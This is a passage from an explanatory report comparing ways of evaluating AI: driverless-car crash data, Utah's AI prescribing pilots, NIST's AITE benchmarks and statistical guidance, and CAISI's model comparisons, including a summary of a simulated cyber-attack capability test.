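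Driverless cars have produced more public monitoring data than most kinds of AI, and people often use it to decide which company is safest. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that much of this data is unsuitable for that comparison because regulators collected it for other purposes.

California long required companies testing driverless cars to report their mileage and their "disengagements", when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Disengagements per mile are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because one may test on quiet suburban roads and another in the middle of San Francisco. A cautious company may also tell its safety drivers to take over early, which raises its disengagement rate but probably makes its tests safer. The earlier reports left out driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation.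 California has since changed what companies must report, so figures from different years may not be comparable.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, collects reports of crashes. Crashes are close to what people mean by danger, but comparing fleets also requires the number of miles each has driven, which the federal crash reports do not supply. If one fleet has 10 crashes in a million miles and another has 30 in 10 million, the second has three times as many crashes but less than a third of the crash rate. Some reports are unverified at first, and several can describe the same crash. Companies also differ in how much they can find out, so one whose cars record more data may report minor bumps that a rival would never learn about.

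Studies that combine crashes with mileage are stronger. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared the company's crash rates over 7.14 million miles without a human at the wheel with estimated rates for human drivers. Such a comparison is fair only if the human figures come from similar roads, places and conditions, and count the same kinds of crash. Human drivers also fail to report many minor crashes, so the researchers have to estimate how many are missing.

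Comparing death rates takes far more driving. If people cause about one death per 100 million miles, by the 3/*n* rule a driverless fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no worse. Lin and colleagues cite research that also estimates that assessing severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. Injuries are more common, so evidence about them accumulates faster. In a later analysis of more than 270 million miles driven up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

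Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large over so many miles. The remaining doubts concern the comparison, which Waymo made itself. Lin and colleagues note that the company has the mileage and detailed records a good study needs, but also has an interest in the result. They don't want to exclude companies' own studies, since outsiders often could not do the work at all. They recommend that companies explain their data and methods and let independent researchers repeat the analysis where possible.

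Lin and colleagues mainly propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what a dataset must contain before anyone uses it to compare systems. For a claim that one driverless taxi is safer than another, the contract would define "safer", for instance as fewer injury crashes. It would also specify the miles to divide crashes by, the cities, roads and weather the claim covers, how each company detects and classifies crashes, who can see the data, and who chose the comparison. The idea is still conceptual and has not been tried on a real dispute. A contract is most useful before release, because a company can't later recover miles or conditions it didn't log.

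In Utah, comparing Doctronic's agreement rate with Nolla's would not show which software is safer, because Doctronic renews familiar drugs and Nolla diagnoses a skin condition.

### Is it right to test on the public?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after patients could use it, and in April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because somebody has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the treatment still works. Patients who keep getting refills without this check may stay on a poor treatment for years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made a similar objection and added that a patient may be overdue for laboratory tests.

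The state refused the demand for an immediate halt. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, so patients were already getting the usual standard of care. They said medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and called each agreement "a controlled test". Their reply addresses the demand for a halt better than it addresses the board's wider concern, because the first phase is meant to decide whether doctors can stop checking every case.

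The case for testing rests partly on the harm that existing care does. Margaret Busse, who heads the commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped the pilot would show where AI could lower costs and improve access. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, says that 125,000 Americans die avoidably each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription. If that is roughly right, delay also harms patients. But patients bear the risk of the pilot, which had not yet shown that the software gets more people to take their medicine.

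Defenders of such trials can also argue that releasing a product without a trial is an experiment too, with more subjects and worse records. This is a good reason not to release untested products, but a weaker reason to run any particular trial, because a regulator can also wait, ask for more tests on past cases, or keep doctors in charge for longer. Utah sensibly starts with full review, so patients face the software's unchecked decisions only after it has met a target. Results from the acne pilot's first 100 patients can't show whether the targets are strict enough.

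Consent also matters. Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain. Nolla's patients give informed consent before they start. Passers-by in the London police trials of face recognition got less than that. Still, someone who can afford $4.99 a month but not a dermatologist has less choice than the consent form suggests. Patients should at least be told which stage of the pilot they are in, because a prescription that two doctors have approved carries a different risk from one that nobody may ever read.

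It is also unclear how far a state can authorise these tests. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether anyone but a licensed human may prescribe the treatment. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) examines the FDA's role in the Doctronic pilot. Utah says its agreements affect only state law and do not change the FDA's authority.

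The dispute has already changed how Utah runs its tests. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on proposals. The office says outside evaluators will vet new proposals. The state has also asked the board to help assess about 40 more. With that many, the same few doctors may have to review new plans before the earlier pilots have produced results to learn from.

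## Have contextual tests replaced fixed benchmarks?

Tests in settings of use have multiplied since 2024, but public bodies still run fixed benchmarks and are starting new ones. In July 2026, while Utah was trying out prescribing software on patients, NIST launched a new programme of fixed-dataset tests. In the same month, NIST's AI centre, CAISI, published two comparisons of American and Chinese models that relied mainly on benchmarks.

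### NIST's new benchmark programme

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) began with tests for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, some participants supply an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, others supply models, and NIST runs the models on the data. Developers learn how their models compare with others, and an organisation with unusual data learns which models can handle it.

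The programme started with three tests. The table shows results from NIST's *AITE Test Results* for an unnamed model, "Example Model 1", the only one listed in August 2026. Lower scores are better.

| Field | The model's task | Items | Measure | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Give the probabilities that a plot of electrical measurements shows two quantum dots (tiny structures that hold single electrons), one or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
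| Genomics | Decide from a picture of part of a genome whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Decide whether three frames from a video show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted sum of two error rates | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The genomics result is easy to misread. In its test plan, NIST (2026) counts a miss when the model accepts a list that contains a mistake, and a false alarm when it rejects a correct list. The score is

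average error rate = (miss rate + false alarm rate) / 2

A model that ignored the pictures and accepted a random 70 per cent of lists would have a miss rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.3, which average 0.5. Accepting any other share at random would also average 0.5. The example model scored 0.561, so it did worse than guessing. Reversing all its answers would have lowered the score to 0.439.

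The public safety score looks much better, but its meaning depends on the weights. A model that always output "no" would miss every event and raise no false alarms, so its score would equal the weight on misses. If that weight were 0.05, this model would score better than the example model.

These first results mainly show that the testing system works. In the first of four phases, NIST (2026) will accept a "very limited number" of further tests and models while it practises working with outsiders. It wants to eventually have hundreds of tests and a leaderboard that names each model. The timing depends on NIST's capacity and how many organisations take part.

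### What withheld data leaves open

AITE keeps its test items at NIST so developers can't train on them. This also lets organisations contribute data they could not publish. NIST posts the results of every system submitted, with the developer's name, which makes it harder to hide a bad score.

Keeping the test items secret doesn't make them representative. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, although some generalisation may become possible once AITE has many datasets. The public safety test, for instance, gives a model three frames to judge. It doesn't measure whether the alerts help staff watching many cameras to respond sooner, which an emergency control room would also need to know.

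Keeping the items secret also stops outsiders from checking the answer key for mistakes. A developer who submits many versions of a model could still use the scores to tune it to the test without seeing the items.

When a private test and a private model belong to different organisations, one side usually has to trust the other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in private benchmarks. Better security could encourage more organisations to share data, but they would still have to choose questions that matter.

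### CAISI's draft practices

CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on running benchmarks, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and cover three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is for technical staff at organisations that develop, buy or test AI.

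In its draft, CAISI first asks evaluators to define their objective because many evaluations, according to NIST, don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. Later practices in the draft include checking the test for bugs, reporting uncertainty, sharing results for individual items and qualifying any claims.

In the draft, CAISI concedes that benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money. It also asked the public when other kinds of test would be more useful.

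Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft pays too little attention to reliability. It points out that two AI agents can have the same accuracy but behave very differently. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks, while another has a 70 per cent chance of solving each task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first solves 70 tasks on all five attempts, while the second does so for only about 17 (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). A company could avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks it fails, but the second could fail on any task.

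The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They propose repeating each task, rewording the instructions and simulating technical faults, which testers can do without recruiting participants. Testers may therefore be able to address some of the gap between benchmark scores and results in use with better benchmarks rather than tests with people.

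### Two points on a few hundred tasks

In February 2026 NIST followed the draft with statistical guidance, NIST AI 800-3. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Buyers usually care about generalised accuracy, but it is less certain because a different sample of questions would have produced a different score.

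A CAISI comparison from July 2026 provides an example. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 489 software repair tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 73.6 per cent. The standard errors were 2.0 and 2.8 points. If the two errors are independent, then

difference = 75.3 − 73.6 = 1.7 points

95 per cent margin of error = 1.96 × √(2.0² + 2.8²) = 6.7 points

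The true difference could plausibly be anything from 5 points in DeepSeek's favour to 8 points in GLM's.

Comparing the models task by task can reduce the margin of error, because models tend to fail on the same hard tasks. If GLM-5.2 solved 30 tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro failed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 22 that GLM-5.2 failed, GLM-5.2 would lead by 8 tasks out of 489, or 1.6 points. That lead would still be within the margin of error of about 2.9 points, so the two models could be equally good.

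NIST also applied a more elaborate method, generalised linear mixed models, to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The method estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. It often gives narrower margins of error, but only if its extra assumptions about the data hold. It can also identify odd questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

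### Measuring a lag in months

CAISI uses a simpler version of this method to compare models. Its first published comparison, in 2025, covered the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is

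*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 per cent of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while the gap appeared to be about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, which is a good safeguard against choosing those that favour one side.

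Two of the nine benchmarks used data withheld from the public. On one of these, PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent. On the public GPQA-Diamond, they scored 90 and 91 per cent. Contamination could explain why the gap was wider on PortBench, but so could a weakness in DeepSeek's programming, since the two benchmarks test different skills.

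These comparisons also depend on the set-up. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a special prompt from its developer. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different instructions, software and limits on the amount of text.

Some of CAISI's tests include more of the setting in which a model would be used. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes gave Kimi K3, a Chinese model, 41 hacking tasks and then had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. This simulation was more realistic than a set of questions, but it had no employees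 at work, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The network also included a deliberately built route for the attacker.

### Cost, speed and use

The kinds of test differ greatly in what they demand, as these examples from the programmes show.

| Test | Cost or workload | People studied | Time | Repeatability | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, a shared task on search | About $1.5 million a year | None in the standard scoring | One year per round | High | Which research to continue |
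| UK AISI and CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 | Computing and staff time | None | Report one week after the model's release | High with identical settings, though single attempts vary | How dangerous a new model might be |
| Singapore hospital's test of report summaries | About 30 hours of staff time | None | Within a three-month pilot | High on the same reports | Whether an application is accurate enough for wider use |
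| Laboratory trial of AI help in biology | More than 22,000 hours of participants' time | 153 | Eight weeks, with results about six months later | Limited, as people and models change | Whether AI helps novices do laboratory work |
| Utah's acne pilot | Doctors' review of every prescription in the first two stages | Up to 500 patients in those stages | One year | Low | Whether to reduce doctors' supervision |

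The costs are in different units, and the cheaper tests benefit from earlier spending, since the hospital already had the reports and medical experts, and other researchers had built the benchmark of 41 hacking tasks. Even so, the difference is large enough to explain why governments use benchmarks to keep up with new models.

A government can use a benchmark to find out within a week that a new model is worse at hacking than its rivals. Utah can't use one to learn whether patients will take a photograph that the software can read, however quickly the benchmark runs. But a year-long trial with patients wouldn't be a sensible way to choose among 20 models when a few hundred questions could rule out most of them.

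### What US policy asks for

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for both fixed benchmarks and contextual tests. Several of the plan's requests, which NIST (2026) lists in a presentation to its advisers, concern models: developing the science of evaluating them, building national-security tests, and studying whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, published by NIST, includes a "CCP alignment score" alongside ordinary benchmark results. The plan also suggests a benchmark for software that detects deepfakes.

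Other requests in the plan require evidence from AI systems in use. The plan calls for guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves. It also calls for NIST to bring together people from fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture and measure how much AI increases productivity "at realistic tasks".

By March 2026, work on the models was further ahead than work on their use. CAISI had published its comparisons and was leading a group of agencies that test models for national-security risks. NIST was still designing pilot projects on productivity in manufacturing and cybersecurity. For healthcare, education and finance, officials were discussing what discourages organisations from using AI. Productivity studies need workplaces and comparison groups, so a slower start doesn't necessarily mean NIST considers them less important.

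Evaluation is also becoming part of government purchasing. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation when those agencies buy AI. Such tests could affect which products civil servants get, so it matters whether agencies look only at model scores or also try the products on their own work.

The public knows much less about the government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials released 132 pages of records after the non-profit Protect Democracy sued. Officials later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much weight the framework gives to benchmarks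 or other evidence.

### Replacement, addition or pilot?

Some evidence suggests that contextual tests are replacing fixed benchmarks. When NIST launched ARIA in 2024, it argued that AI model testing had to broaden as AI became part of daily life. Older benchmarks are also becoming less useful. All five models in CAISI's July 2026 comparison scored above 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond and at least 95 per cent on three mathematics tests, which leaves little room to distinguish between them.

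But these agencies do not appear to be abandoning benchmarks. CAISI responded to high scores by building harder benchmarks, such as PortBench, and NIST continued to run shared tasks. It had announced one series, GenAI, a month before ARIA. In GenAI, some teams' systems produce text or images and other teams try to detect that a machine made them. NIST scheduled new GenAI challenges on text and image watermarks for October 2026. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes Britain's AISI working with a research coalition to make benchmark results easier to reproduce.

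Official guidance best fits the view that contextual tests supplement fixed benchmarks. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls automated tests "increasingly central" but suggests combining them with other methods in a "layered" approach. It warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

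NIST's recent publications cover several of these layers. Besides its guidance on benchmarks, it has drafted the TEVV-Athlon framework for tests designed around a particular use, and in March 2026 it published a study of the challenges of monitoring AI systems after release. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a further draft, released on 24 November, on measuring uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", a term NIST has begun using for AI.) The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

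However, guidance shows only what officials recommend, and much of it is voluntary or still in draft. Singapore's pilot is stronger evidence that contextual tests have been added to benchmarks, because 17 organisations tested applications they were using or planned to use.

In American federal testing of language models, contextual tests largely remain pilots, while official findings rely mainly on benchmarks. CAISI's benchmark results support public government findings about how far China is behind. By contrast, ARIA had tested seven applications by its 2025 report, and NIST had listed no full evaluation by June 2026. But NIST's newest benchmark programme is hardly more established, with three tests and one example model.

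This reading fits other public bodies less well. Utah decides whether the software may prescribe with less supervision partly by whether doctors agree with it on real patients. British police have used tests with volunteers in real crowds to justify returning to live face recognition, and Essex Police paused its cameras after such a test. A regulator deciding what software may do to patients or passers-by has good reason to give a test in use more weight than a benchmark, even if the agency that compares new models every few weeks gives benchmarks more weight.
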